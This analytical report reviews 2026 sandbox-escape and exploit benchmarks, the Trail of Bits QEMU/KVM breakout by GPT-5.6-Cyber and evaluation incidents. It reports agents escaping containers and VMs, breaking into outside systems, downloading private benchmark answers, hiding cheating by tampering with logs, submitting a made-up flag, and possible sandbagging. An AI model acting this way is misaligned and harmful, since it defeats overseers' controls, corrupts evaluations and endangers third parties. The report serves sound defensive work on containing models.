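Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code for 21 of the 41 flaws, counting both the plain and coached versions. They also describe an exploit that worked almost every time, although the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the exploit's approach with another specialist, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public description of the technique, which is good evidence against simple memorization.

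The post also complicates Lee and Brumley's account of their independence from Anthropic. They write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's designers then verified the results and transcripts. Automatic grading makes favourable scoring unlikely, but readers should know who ran the tests.

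Cheng and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview can build "full end-to-end exploits on the world's most widely-used software". This conclusion goes beyond the results of the two benchmarks. The V8 exploits gain control of one process, and a complete attack on a browser user would also have to get past the protections around that process. ExploitGym's kernel exploits reach further into the machine, but only three of Mythos Preview's worked with the defences on.

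### Scores of later models

Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. On ExploitBench, a broadly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly matched Mythos Preview after about two months. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's figures of 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the model earned 70% of the available credit in the coached version.

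Anthropic switched off Opus 5's safeguards for this test, so ordinary users wouldn't get the same help with exploits. It also says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. If so, the skill at writing exploits came with general ability, and an operator can't assume that a model sold for ordinary coding lacks it.

The models differ more in complete exploits than in partial credit. Anthropic gave each model five runs per flaw in both the plain and coached versions, or 410 runs per model. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Claude Mythos 5 produced 132. Claude Mythos 5.1 produced 222, or 54% of its runs, according to Anthropic's September system card. These are counts of runs, so they can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18 flaws out of 41.

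ExploitGym's later scores are less informative because Anthropic used a version with 869 tasks, showed the totals only in charts and let each model judge its own exploits. As thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in two hours but fell behind in six. A longer time limit therefore matters when comparing strong models, as it did for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

### From exploit scores to escape ability

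To escape a patched container, a model has to find a flaw, reach it from inside the container, turn it into control of the kernel, and use that control on the host. The benchmarks cover different parts of this process.

| Step | ExploitGym's kernel tasks | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Supplied | Supplied through the patch |
| Trigger it | Supplied | Tested |
| Build a working exploit | Tested | Tested |
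| Start inside a restricted sandbox | Partly: the exploit starts there, but the model develops it elsewhere | No: the V8 sandbox restricts memory inside one program |
| Reach the host | Yes, the virtual machine hosting nsjail | No |

With the defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded eight times and Mythos Preview three times. These are the results in either benchmark closest to a container escape. But the models had advantages that a confined agent usually lacks: the target's source code and exact kernel, a separate place to develop the exploit, and a target that restarted after each crash. In SandboxEscapeBench, a crash usually ended the attempt.

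The largest advantage was being given the flaw. Anthropic's internal test on open-source programs gives some idea of how a model performs without it. The model gets a starting point in a fully patched program but no clue about any flaw. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, but it gained control over what the program would run next on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. All the targets had inputs already known to crash them, so even finding a crash was probably easier than it would be in a hypervisor or a well-tested part of the kernel.

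A high ExploitGym score therefore isn't a lower bound on escape ability. A model may exploit many supplied flaws and still fail to escape a sandbox with no known flaw within its reach. The early version of Mythos Preview that outside partners tested failed in this way against a patched sandbox.

A low ExploitGym score also doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability to escape a sandbox. Opus 4.6 exploited one kernel flaw out of 193 on ExploitGym, and none with the defences on, yet it solved 14 of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks. Some of those 18 tasks involved misconfigurations, which don't require a memory exploit, and the others used flaws with published exploits. An operator who looked only at the model's ExploitGym score would have badly underestimated the risk from an outdated or carelessly configured host.

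A low average success rate across many flaws can also understate the danger, because an attacker needs to exploit only one. With the defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on eight kernel tasks, or about 4%. If a neglected host had 20 such flaws within reach, and the model had an independent 4% chance of exploiting each, it would have a 56% chance of exploiting at least one. Real flaws aren't independent or equally hard to exploit, but the example shows why the average success rate per flaw shouldn't be read as the chance of escape.

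ExploitBench is less relevant to containers. The most a model can achieve in it is running arbitrary code in a process, which an agent in a container is already allowed to do. The skill may matter more for virtual machines, because taking control of a VMM's process from inside a guest also involves corrupting memory and working around address randomization, as in V8. But the code is different, and an attacker in the guest may have fewer ways to influence the VMM's memory than JavaScript provides in V8. Testing the same models on ExploitBench and against a real VMM would show how well the skill transfers.

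## Trail of Bits' test of GPT-5.6-Cyber against a QEMU/KVM virtual machine

In August 2026 Artem Dinaburg, an engineer at Trail of Bits, reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had broken out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own development computer three times. The first attempt froze the host before the model could get the flag, so it is doubtful whether it counts. In the third, the model combined three zero-days with an older flaw to escape from a copy of QEMU that Dinaburg had just built from the latest source code. Dinaburg ran the test alone, with one model on one computer.

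### The set-up

Trail of Bits had early access to the model through Patch the Planet, which a reader's comment under Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) describes as a joint initiative of OpenAI and Trail of Bits to help secure open-source software. Dinaburg used the kind of VM that he would normally choose as a sandbox. The host ran Debian 12, an older release of the Debian distribution. (A distribution is a packaged edition of Linux whose maintainers select and update the software in it.)

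He told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest and had to break out of the VM and read a flag file on the host. The agent ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that keeps it working towards a goal, and it could start other agents to help. It downloaded source code and research papers and kept a log of its findings.

Dinaburg says he gave little guidance and that his main job was to restart the computer by hand when the agent froze it. Between rounds, he also updated or rebuilt the software the agent had attacked. He does not publish his prompts, the number of restarts or the number of tokens the agent used, so outsiders can't check how much help it had.

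### Three rounds against a moving target

| Round | Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12, not fully updated | A recently disclosed flaw in KVM | The host froze; no clean escape |
| 2 | Debian 12 with its latest updates | Two flaws in a networking library, one published and one fixed without a security notice | Escape |
| 3 | Debian 12's kernel, with QEMU and the library built from the latest source | Three zero-days and a KVM flaw whose fix had not reached Debian 12 | Escape |

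The host froze about an hour into the first round. Dinaburg mentions roughly 12 hours of sustained work but does not say how they were split among the rounds. Edera takes this figure as the total for all three.

The flaw in the first round, called Januscape, affects hosts that allow nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. Dinaburg writes that no public exploit existed and that the agent had built one, which failed when the agent tried it. But *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) mentions a published demonstration program that crashes the host from inside a guest, and the agent's exploit had the same visible effect. Dinaburg has "no doubt" that more revision would have produced an escape. He may be right, but the observed result was a denial of service that anyone could already cause with the public program.

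In the second round, the agent attacked libslirp, a library that gives a virtual machine its network connection. One flaw let a privileged guest read the QEMU process's memory on the host. The agent combined this flaw with a second one, which libslirp's developers had already fixed, and could then read and change the host's memory. Dinaburg, who had not known what libslirp was until the agent broke out through it, calls the rest of the escape trivial.

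Dinaburg then built a version of QEMU with only the features he needed. The agent first tried to exploit a printing service on the host and then flaws in the processor, but neither worked. It then searched the source code of the host's kernel, QEMU and related libraries, and Dinaburg lists eight flaws it found in this search. Six had no fix at the time. The final exploit used four of the eight: one in QEMU, one in libslirp and two in KVM's memory management. Together they gave the guest control over memory on the host.

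Ordinary restrictions helped block two of the flaws the agent did not use. The agent could not exploit a memory error in QEMU's display code because Dinaburg had switched the display off. A flaw in the printing service would have let the agent overwrite files as root, but AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, blocked access to the necessary files.

### What the design leaves open

Unlike testers who use Inspect, Dinaburg started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine, because he expected escape attempts to crash the VM. This put the agent on the machine that held the flag, so it could have cheated, but he accepted that risk because he could audit any final exploit.

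An audit can establish that the exploit works from inside the guest. Dinaburg says in his bug report to QEMU's developers, *VAPIC writable ROM alias can escape the option-ROM window*, that he demonstrated the complete chain from a Debian 12 guest. Auditing the exploit doesn't remove the advantage of having developed it on the host, where an agent can look up the exact software versions and settings and see how each failed attempt affected the machine. An agent whose commands ran only in the guest would have to infer much of this. Trail of Bits does not say how much the agent used its access to the host. The success in round three is therefore stronger evidence that the model can find the flaws and write the exploit than that it could do so while confined to the guest.

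The QEMU zero-day takes effect only after the virtual machine goes to sleep and wakes up again, a condition that is in the bug report but not the blog post. Dinaburg argues that an attacker could wait for this to happen in normal use. He doesn't say what woke the machine in the successful run, which matters because the agent had access to the host. This chain might not work on a server whose virtual machines never sleep.

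QEMU also seems to have run without its optional system-call filter. The command line in the bug report starts QEMU directly and does not turn the filter on. If the filter was also off in round two, the agent had one fewer barrier to cross after taking over the QEMU process. The filter might have made less difference in round three, because one of the KVM flaws gave the guest write access to part of the host's physical memory.

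The distribution's age matters most in the second round, where the agent escaped through a library flaw that newer distributions had already fixed. It matters less in the third, because QEMU and libslirp were new. But the host still ran Debian 12's kernel, and kernel developers had already fixed one of the chain's four flaws in their current version, so that exact chain would have failed on the newest kernel. The agent might have found a replacement, but Dinaburg did not test this. He showed that the model could find three zero-days and use them in a working escape, a slightly weaker result than escaping a fully updated host.

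Dinaburg had also switched off the kernel's mitigations for processor flaws, which in principle made the host easier to attack. The agent tried to exploit this in round three but found the results too unreliable and used other flaws instead, so the missing mitigations do not explain its success.

The test did not measure how often GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeds, although Dinaburg writes that "the frequency and manner of its success" removed his doubts. Each round had a different target and one reported run, which continued through crashes and restarts. A single success leaves the true success rate very uncertain, as it does for Anthropic's requested sandbox escape.

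The discovery of the zero-days is still valid, because a flaw in QEMU exists however often the model finds it, and Dinaburg checked the affected code and its effect himself before reporting it. But the test was not repeated, so nobody can estimate how often GPT-5.6-Cyber would escape. It also included no other model or human for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the result was due to this particular model.

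### Calif's escape and the human record

No one seems to have independently repeated Dinaburg's test. The closest comparison is *MAD Bugs*, in which the security firm Calif describes an escape from QEMU that it developed with Anthropic's Claude in April 2026. The target was UTM, an application that packages QEMU for Apple computers. Calif first asked Claude to look for new flaws and for ones that QEMU had fixed since the version included in UTM. After about a dozen short prompts, Claude had written some 1,500 lines of code that ran from an unprivileged process in the guest and opened the calculator on the host.

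The flaw was an arithmetic overflow in QEMU's emulated graphics device, which let the guest write outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker also needed a way to read the host's memory, to get around address randomization. Calif told Claude to look for one, and Claude found it by combining the flaw with two other parts of QEMU. Calif believes nobody had published this technique before. It works only if the guest can reach QEMU's remote-display service, which is off by default in UTM but common on servers.

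Someone had already reported the flaw, which Calif at first thought was new. QEMU had fixed it in version 11.0.0 but not in its older 10.x versions. Calif can't tell from the transcript whether Claude discovered the flaw independently or worked backwards from the public fix. Calif's result is therefore weaker evidence of zero-day discovery than Dinaburg's third round, but it is better evidence about the exploit itself, because Calif published the code and described the prompts. Like Dinaburg's test, it has no success rate.

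Humans and conventional tools have also found flaws in this software. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, credits the researcher Hyunwoo Kim with Januscape and, a month earlier, the first public escape from KVM on ARM processors. In August it reported a third KVM escape by Kim, called Zapscape. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026) reports that in March engineers at Amazon found another flaw in the same area by fuzzing.

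Both KVM flaws in Dinaburg's third round were in shadow paging, which keeps track of memory for nested guests, as were Zapscape and Amazon's flaw. The agent could read the earlier fixes and may have used them as a hint about where to look, although Trail of Bits doesn't say that it did. Given the overlap, the third-round chain may have depended on nested virtualization, as Januscape did. If so, an operator could have blocked it by turning that feature off.

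### The delay between a fix and its arrival

Most of the known flaws in these tests already had a fix somewhere. Developers publish fixes in the current version of their software, known as "upstream". A distribution such as Debian keeps older versions for stability, so its maintainers have to copy important fixes back into them, which is called backporting. Until they do, an attacker can read the public fix and work out what it repairs.

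Januscape became public on 6 July 2026. Five days later, Arnold still listed fixes as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in his table and advised operators to consider disabling nested virtualization in the meantime.

The delay was longer for the published libslirp flaw. OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-9539* (2026), dates from 24 June and rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. Ubuntu's security notice, *USN-8550-1* (2026), followed three weeks later. Debian fixed the flaw in Debian 13, but its *CVE-2026-9539* entry still lists Debian 12 as vulnerable. The entry gives the reason for postponing the fix as "Minor issue, OOB read", meaning that the flaw only lets an attacker read memory out of bounds.

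That rating is reasonable for the flaw in isolation, since reading memory does not give an attacker control of the host. In round two, however, the flaw provided half of an escape. Maintainers who rate flaws one at a time will tend to underestimate those that are dangerous mainly in combination. This mistake is more serious when an agent can search for combinations for hours.

Some fixes never enter this process, so a host can install every available security update and still have the flaws they correct. The second libslirp flaw in round two had no entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, and Debian's kernel lacked one of the KVM fixes because nobody had recognised it as a security fix.

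The same could happen to the QEMU zero-day. Dinaburg told QEMU's developers that he was not sure it counted as a security flaw, because by itself it breaks a barrier inside the guest and does not reach the host. According to QEMU's *Security* chapter, some flaws fall outside the full security process even when they affect virtual machines that QEMU is meant to isolate. If QEMU treats this flaw as an ordinary bug, distributions may have no prompt to backport the fix.

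Debian was encouraging users to move on from Debian 12. According to Debian's *Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team* (2026), regular support ended on 12 July, and a separate team took over security updates until 2028. Upgrading to Debian 13 would have fixed the published flaw from round two, but libslirp would still have had open flaws. Debian's list shows five in Debian 12 and five in Debian 13, all fixed in the development versions. Dinaburg concludes that operators now need a distribution that updates quickly.

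### Objections and replies

Trail of Bits titled its post *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. A commenter on the discussion forum Hacker News objected that the problem is flaws in the virtualization software, and that models have no special power to get past a virtual machine. The commenter argued that if developers keep running models against the best virtualization software and fixing the flaws they find, there will eventually be little left to exploit. Others replied that QEMU and KVM may be too large to fix completely, and that updates arrive too slowly when a published flaw soon becomes a working exploit.

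The objection is a good one to the title, but it hardly conflicts with Dinaburg's conclusion that an "off-the-shelf VM" is no longer enough. He even recommends another virtual machine monitor, Firecracker. The two sides disagree mainly about timescale. Repeated testing and repair may well make virtual machines much safer in a few years, but an evaluator choosing a sandbox today has to rely on current software. Anthropic's count of unpatched flaws showed that repair is lagging so far.

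Some commenters on Schneier's post blamed the test conditions. One argued that a secure sandbox can't allow outside research, and doubted that the model would have had much success with only local tools. Internet access probably did help in the first two rounds, which relied on published information. It mattered less for the unpublished zero-days, although the agent still needed source code to search. Mythos Preview had found its VMM flaw offline. Another commenter said that virtual machines were never sandboxes. QEMU's developers disagree, at least for supported configurations, where their security model treats the guest as untrusted.

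A more serious objection is that QEMU's size makes it an easier target than Firecracker, so success against it is weak evidence that a model could escape the hardest virtual machines. One Hacker News commenter found it "bizarre" to attack QEMU when people had escaped from it so many times. QEMU is still a relevant target because Dinaburg used it as his own sandbox and, according to Calif, it powers most Linux virtualization systems.

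Another commenter defended QEMU in more detail. Its developers maintain a secure subset that excludes libslirp, the commenter wrote, so operators who need this kind of networking should use passt, a newer replacement. The QEMU zero-day was a logic error that could not produce an escape by itself, and the worst flaws were in KVM. According to a reader of Schneier's post, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said in the same discussion that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed the affected feature, and linked to a patch.

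This defence is persuasive for QEMU but less reassuring for people who use KVM with another virtual machine monitor. Replacing libslirp would have blocked the second escape and removed one step from the third, but it would not have fixed KVM. Edera attributes all three escapes to C code that handles untrusted guest data. That fits the libslirp flaws reasonably well, but Januscape was an error in KVM's memory management, and the QEMU zero-day was a logic error that a memory-safe language would not necessarily have prevented. Edera sells a rival product and discloses that Trail of Bits has audited it.

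## What the tests measure, and how they compare with the breakouts of 2026

There are now about ten published tests in this field, including the escapes from QEMU. The tests differ so much in target, flaws and budget that few of the results can be compared directly.

| Test | Boundary | Flaws | Attempts | Budget per attempt | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench, first round | Container | Planted, already public | 5 per task | 2.5 million tokens | Oxford and AISI | Best models escaped in about half of attempts |
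| SandboxEscapeBench, second round | Container | Planted, already public | 5 per task | 100 million tokens | Oxford and AISI | Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of attempts and solved all 18 tasks |
| ExploitGym, kernel tasks | Container-like sandbox | Real, fixed, supplied to the model | 1 per task | 2 hours | University researchers with AI companies | GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of 193 flaws, or 8 with defences on |
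| ExploitBench | Memory sandbox inside V8 | Real, fixed, supplied to the model | 3 per flaw | 300 turns | Lee and Brumley, with Anthropic | Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code for 18 of 41 flaws |
| VMM search | Unnamed VMM | Real, unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic | One flaw, no working exploit |
| Requested escape | Unnamed sandbox and its network limits | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic | Escape |
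| Patched-sandbox test | Unnamed sandbox | Real, unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic's outside partners | No new exploit |
| Open-ended test of Edera | Xen-based VM | Real, unknown | 1 | Several days | Edera | No escape by Opus 4.6 |
| QEMU/KVM test | VM | Real, including three zero-days | 1 reported run in each of 3 rounds | About 12 hours of sustained work, split unclear | Trail of Bits | One frozen host, two escapes |
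| Firecracker test | MicroVM | Real | Not reported | Not reported | Trail of Bits | Frozen host, no escape |

Edera's re-run of the 18 container tasks is missing from the table because no model seems to have taken part in it.

### Repeatable scores and one-off searches

Models succeeded less often when they had less help and less code to attack. They did best on planted misconfigurations and published flaws, and much worse when testers supplied kernel flaws but left the defences on. In the tests where nobody is known to have planted or supplied a flaw, they escaped only from one engineer's QEMU virtual machine and one unidentified sandbox.

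This order is plausible, but the evidence for the hardest targets comes from very few attempts, and those attempts used different models. Only Trail of Bits tried the same model on two kinds of virtual machine. Edera used Opus 4.6, which is presumably weaker than GPT-5.6-Cyber at this work, so we can't tell from the two failures whether Edera's product or Firecracker is harder to escape.

Testers can rerun a benchmark with planted flaws on a new model next year, and if they keep the budget and prompt the same, any change in the score will come from the model. They can't repeat an open-ended search this way, because once the maintainers fix a flaw, testing the next model on the current version measures whether it can find a different one. Testing it on the old version isn't equivalent either, because the fix is public and the model may have read about it.

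Testers usually keep the details of a flaw secret until the fix comes out, so outsiders can't easily repeat the search before then. Anthropic said in April that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly describe them. Trail of Bits also withheld the details of one KVM flaw while the fix was on its way to stable kernels. An independent team may never be able to repeat such a search under the original conditions.

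Open-ended searches also get slightly harder each time a maintainer fixes a flaw that a model found. If a 2027 model escaped from an up-to-date QEMU virtual machine about as often as GPT-5.6-Cyber did, it could still be more skilled.

### Why a fixed public set stops being useful

SandboxEscapeBench had a low ceiling because even its longest tasks would take an expert only about two hours. Mythos Preview reached that ceiling within two months of the benchmark's release.

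Marchand and colleagues contrast this with Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag tasks where scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months. The comparison exaggerates how much progress has sped up, because SandboxEscapeBench's scores started much higher and its second round allowed a larger token budget.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is harder to determine. OpenAI writes in its technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal evaluations, despite many attempts. This implies that models have solved each of the other 700 (78%) at least once, though no single model is known to have solved them all, and OpenAI allowed some of its agents very large budgets. Mythos Preview solved 157 with one two-hour attempt per task. But if most of the remaining 198 are impossible, as ExploitGym's designers suspected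 of some tasks, the benchmark is much closer to saturation than it appears from its published scores.

A public set can also lose its value through contamination, when a model has already seen the tasks or their solutions. Marchand and colleagues print an excerpt from an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the intended technique as that of a public exploit from 2014, which it named. The model still had to write its own version, which failed at first, and correct it until it worked.

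Remembering old exploits makes an agent more dangerous to an operator, because it can use them on an unpatched host. But a model that had read a solution to one of the 18 tasks would score higher without being any better at escaping from other containers. AISI's private tasks could help separate these two effects, because if a model did much better on public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, memory of the benchmark would probably explain the difference. Marchand and colleagues report scores only for the public set.

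A model can contaminate a test while taking it, even if its training data was clean, so private tasks stay private only if the model can't reach them. According to OpenAI, its agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, another security benchmark, during the July attack, and one agent placed an encrypted copy of a private archive in a public dataset. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their own evaluation.

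OpenAI found similar cheating during training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Removing benchmark answers from the training data would not stop a model that had learned to look for them.

### Failures that don't show a lack of skill

A model that refuses or gives up can look less capable than it is. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 gave up early in nearly all of its reviewed failures, regularly stopping after 20 to 30 commands. In one attempt, it submitted a made-up flag stating that escape was not possible.

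Marchand and colleagues found that models often refused in one message, continued after the automatic prompt and went on to solve the task. One attempt by GPT-5-mini contains 100 refusals. The number of refusals therefore does not show how much refusing lowered a score.

Persistence can also change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI trained the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, and it says the models involved rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Someone who judged OpenAI's models by GPT-5.2's 27% success rate would have had little warning of that persistence, even if the models' skills had barely improved.

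The prompt and the surrounding software also affect how often a model attacks. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the prompt and software that OpenAI gives its customers, even though the model's skill was the same. A low rate of break-ins under a customer prompt is useful information about that product, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

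A model might also fail on purpose, for example because it reasons that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. None of the published escape tests reports a case, but SandboxEscapeBench's checks were not designed to find one. The team's scan of the original nine models found agents that had made their own task impossible, for instance by deleting a critical file. These were mostly smaller GPT models and freely downloadable models, so they probably did this by accident, though deliberate sabotage could produce the same logs.

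The benchmark's other versions allow a partial check for sandbagging. If a model fails even when given the reference solution, the reason is probably not a lack of skill. Testers can also read the model's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from automatic graders, and OpenAI says their written reasoning was highly explicit about this. Those agents were cheating to raise their scores, but the same method might expose sandbagging, though only while models write down what they intend to do.

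### Which boundaries failed in the 2026 incidents

The published tests asked models to escape or to write exploits. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of an evaluation without any such request.

OpenAI's network restriction was supposed to let agents reach only an internal service for installing software, but they exploited a zero-day in that service to get to the internet and then into Hugging Face. None of the benchmarks in the table targets a service of this kind. The closest warning was the escape Anthropic requested, in which a model got from a few permitted services to the wider internet.

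OpenAI's containers failed as well. On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and on 19 July, agents used a published kernel flaw to escape from a container to its host machine. The 19 July escape was predictable from SandboxEscapeBench, because several models had already solved most of its kernel tasks. OpenAI does not identify the weakness used on 9 July, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark covers it.

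Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models did not have to get past a container, a virtual machine or a network rule, and no escape test would have predicted the break-ins.

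AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but none broke out of its virtual machine or tried to. An escape test would not have predicted these actions either, because it measures whether a model can get out, not what the model does with access it already has.

AISI has since examined that second question more directly. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install or depend on.

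The gap between the rates in the Anthropic and AISI reports, about 0.004% and 8% of runs, doesn't show that Anthropic's models were safer. AISI gave agents internet access throughout one difficult evaluation, while Anthropic reviewed many evaluations and does not state how many had an open connection. An Anthropic model, Mythos 5, also took 17 of the 19 actions at AISI. These must have occurred in nine of its 43 runs, since the other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even that rate is hard to generalise, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

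### Conditions that the tests leave out

In all three organisations' evaluations, some agents went out of bounds after the intended route was blocked or appeared to be. OpenAI's agents used the package service as an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Those tasks make up only 22% of ExploitGym, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one solved by at least one model.

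In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to a real one. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, though others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. SandboxEscapeBench can't show how a model reacts to such obstacles, because every task has a solution and the model is told to escape.

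The benchmarks also treat attempts as separate. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of escaping. About ten would escape if they worked separately. But if they ran one after another and could leave notes, the first success would come after about 100 attempts on average, and the remaining 900 agents could then try the same method. OpenAI's agents shared credentials, tools and results through the message board, so an average success rate from isolated attempts could greatly understate how many would get out.

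OpenAI's own records contained better warnings than any benchmark could have provided. Agents had used the package service to reach the internet in May, and by early July they had taken administrator control of the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the escapes on 9 July but excludes the warnings in May and the kernel exploit on 19 July.

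### Configuration failures and escape ability

One can read the incidents as configuration failures that provide little evidence about whether models can break out of a sandbox. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own case, calling it "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model and its tools.) The Claude models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not deliberately try to escape. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think that the systems they found were part of the exercise.

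As an assessment of what Anthropic's incidents show about escape ability, that reading is fair, and it applies even more clearly to AISI's incidents, where the internet connection was intentional. But it doesn't excuse everything the models did. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on.

The reading fails for OpenAI, whose agents could defeat barriers that were working as designed. The company had made mistakes, including giving many agents the same credential and leaving a published flaw in a kernel. But on 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weak points it knew about in the package service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got through the service using another flaw that nobody had known about. One of the agents that became root on 9 July also had to exploit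 the package service, because OpenAI's network controls blocked it from reaching the internet from the virtual machine.

Another interpretation is that configuration mistakes were often to blame, so the ability to find them matters most. The test results support this. Nearly all the escapes in SandboxEscapeBench's first round came through misconfigurations, and during development models also found login settings that the benchmark's designers had overlooked. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its incident, warning that agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

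The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support this reading less than they seem to, because an agent that finds an open internet connection has not shown much skill at finding weaknesses. They are better evidence of how often testers misjudge the access they have given. Anthropic and its partner did not know about the open connection until they reviewed the records, and the earliest incident dated from April.

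The second reading is still the better guide to most sandboxes, because real ones often contain mistakes, and the strongest models could already exploit many such mistakes in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench. An evaluator would therefore learn little about a new model from another high score on misconfiguration tasks, and would learn more by having a capable model search the actual test environment for mistakes.

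## Using the results to set the isolation for the next evaluation

An evaluator has to choose a sandbox for a new model before anyone has measured what the model can do. For most evaluations, the evaluator can pick a sandbox stronger than any the last model could have broken and accept the extra overhead. An escape test is harder to plan, because its outer sandbox has to withstand the same ability that the test measures.

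### Choosing the outer sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench avoids part of this problem by testing only container escapes and running the container inside a virtual machine. That was reasonable in March 2026, when no published test had shown a model escaping from a virtual machine. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a QEMU/KVM machine, and QEMU and KVM are among the options for the benchmark's outer sandbox. Running the 18 tasks on that model with either as the outer sandbox now means relying on a kind of boundary the model has already broken, though under easier conditions.

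The previous model's results are a poor guide to the isolation the next model needs unless the evaluator adds a wide margin. Marchand and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months later. Careful configuration alone would have stopped nearly every escape in the benchmark's first round, but by the time of that announcement it was no longer enough on an unpatched host.

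According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September that developers attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints, copies of the new model saved partway through training. The attacker is then almost as capable as the model the sandbox will have to hold. But each attack is also an escape test and needs its own outer sandbox, which may be why OpenAI makes these attacks "subject to a safety analysis".

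At some point evaluators need a boundary that doesn't depend on how well the model exploits software. A dedicated machine with no connection to anything valuable comes closest, if they wipe it afterwards and guard the channel that carries commands in and results out. Testing a new model there first and relaxing the isolation later is safer than starting with a container and learning from an escape that the container was too weak.

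### What the existing guidance recommends

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats a hypervisor as the minimum. According to Marchand and colleagues, it also recommends running a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the workload does not need. The inner container makes it harder for an attacker to gain root access in the guest, which was necessary to exploit both the Firecracker and Kata flaws described earlier.

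A container on a rented cloud machine runs on a hypervisor, so it arguably meets the NCSC's minimum. But if that machine also holds other sandboxes or the testers' credentials, a model that escapes from the container can reach them without attacking the hypervisor.

Marchand and colleagues consider plain Docker insufficient by default and recommend using their benchmark to stress-test particular configurations. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which AISI released in August 2025, offers Docker, Kubernetes and, for high-risk evaluations, virtual machines run with Proxmox. A full virtual machine is its strongest option, but GPT-5.6-Cyber broke that kind of boundary a year later. AISI considers host isolation, network isolation and tooling, which covers the tools the model gets and whether it can run code at all. It says that more capable models and higher stakes call for a more secure sandbox,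 but leaves the choice to the senior staff and technical leads responsible for each evaluation.

Besides a smaller virtual machine monitor and faster updates, Trail of Bits recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, monitoring them actively, limiting how long they can run and starting each use in a fresh environment. A fresh environment stops an agent from leaving tools or notes for the next agent. A time limit would have helped in Trail of Bits' own test, but many useful evaluations also take hours.

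Companies that sell software for agents have moved in the same direction. NVIDIA advises separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. Docker is best known for containers, but its *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM instead of relying on a shared kernel.

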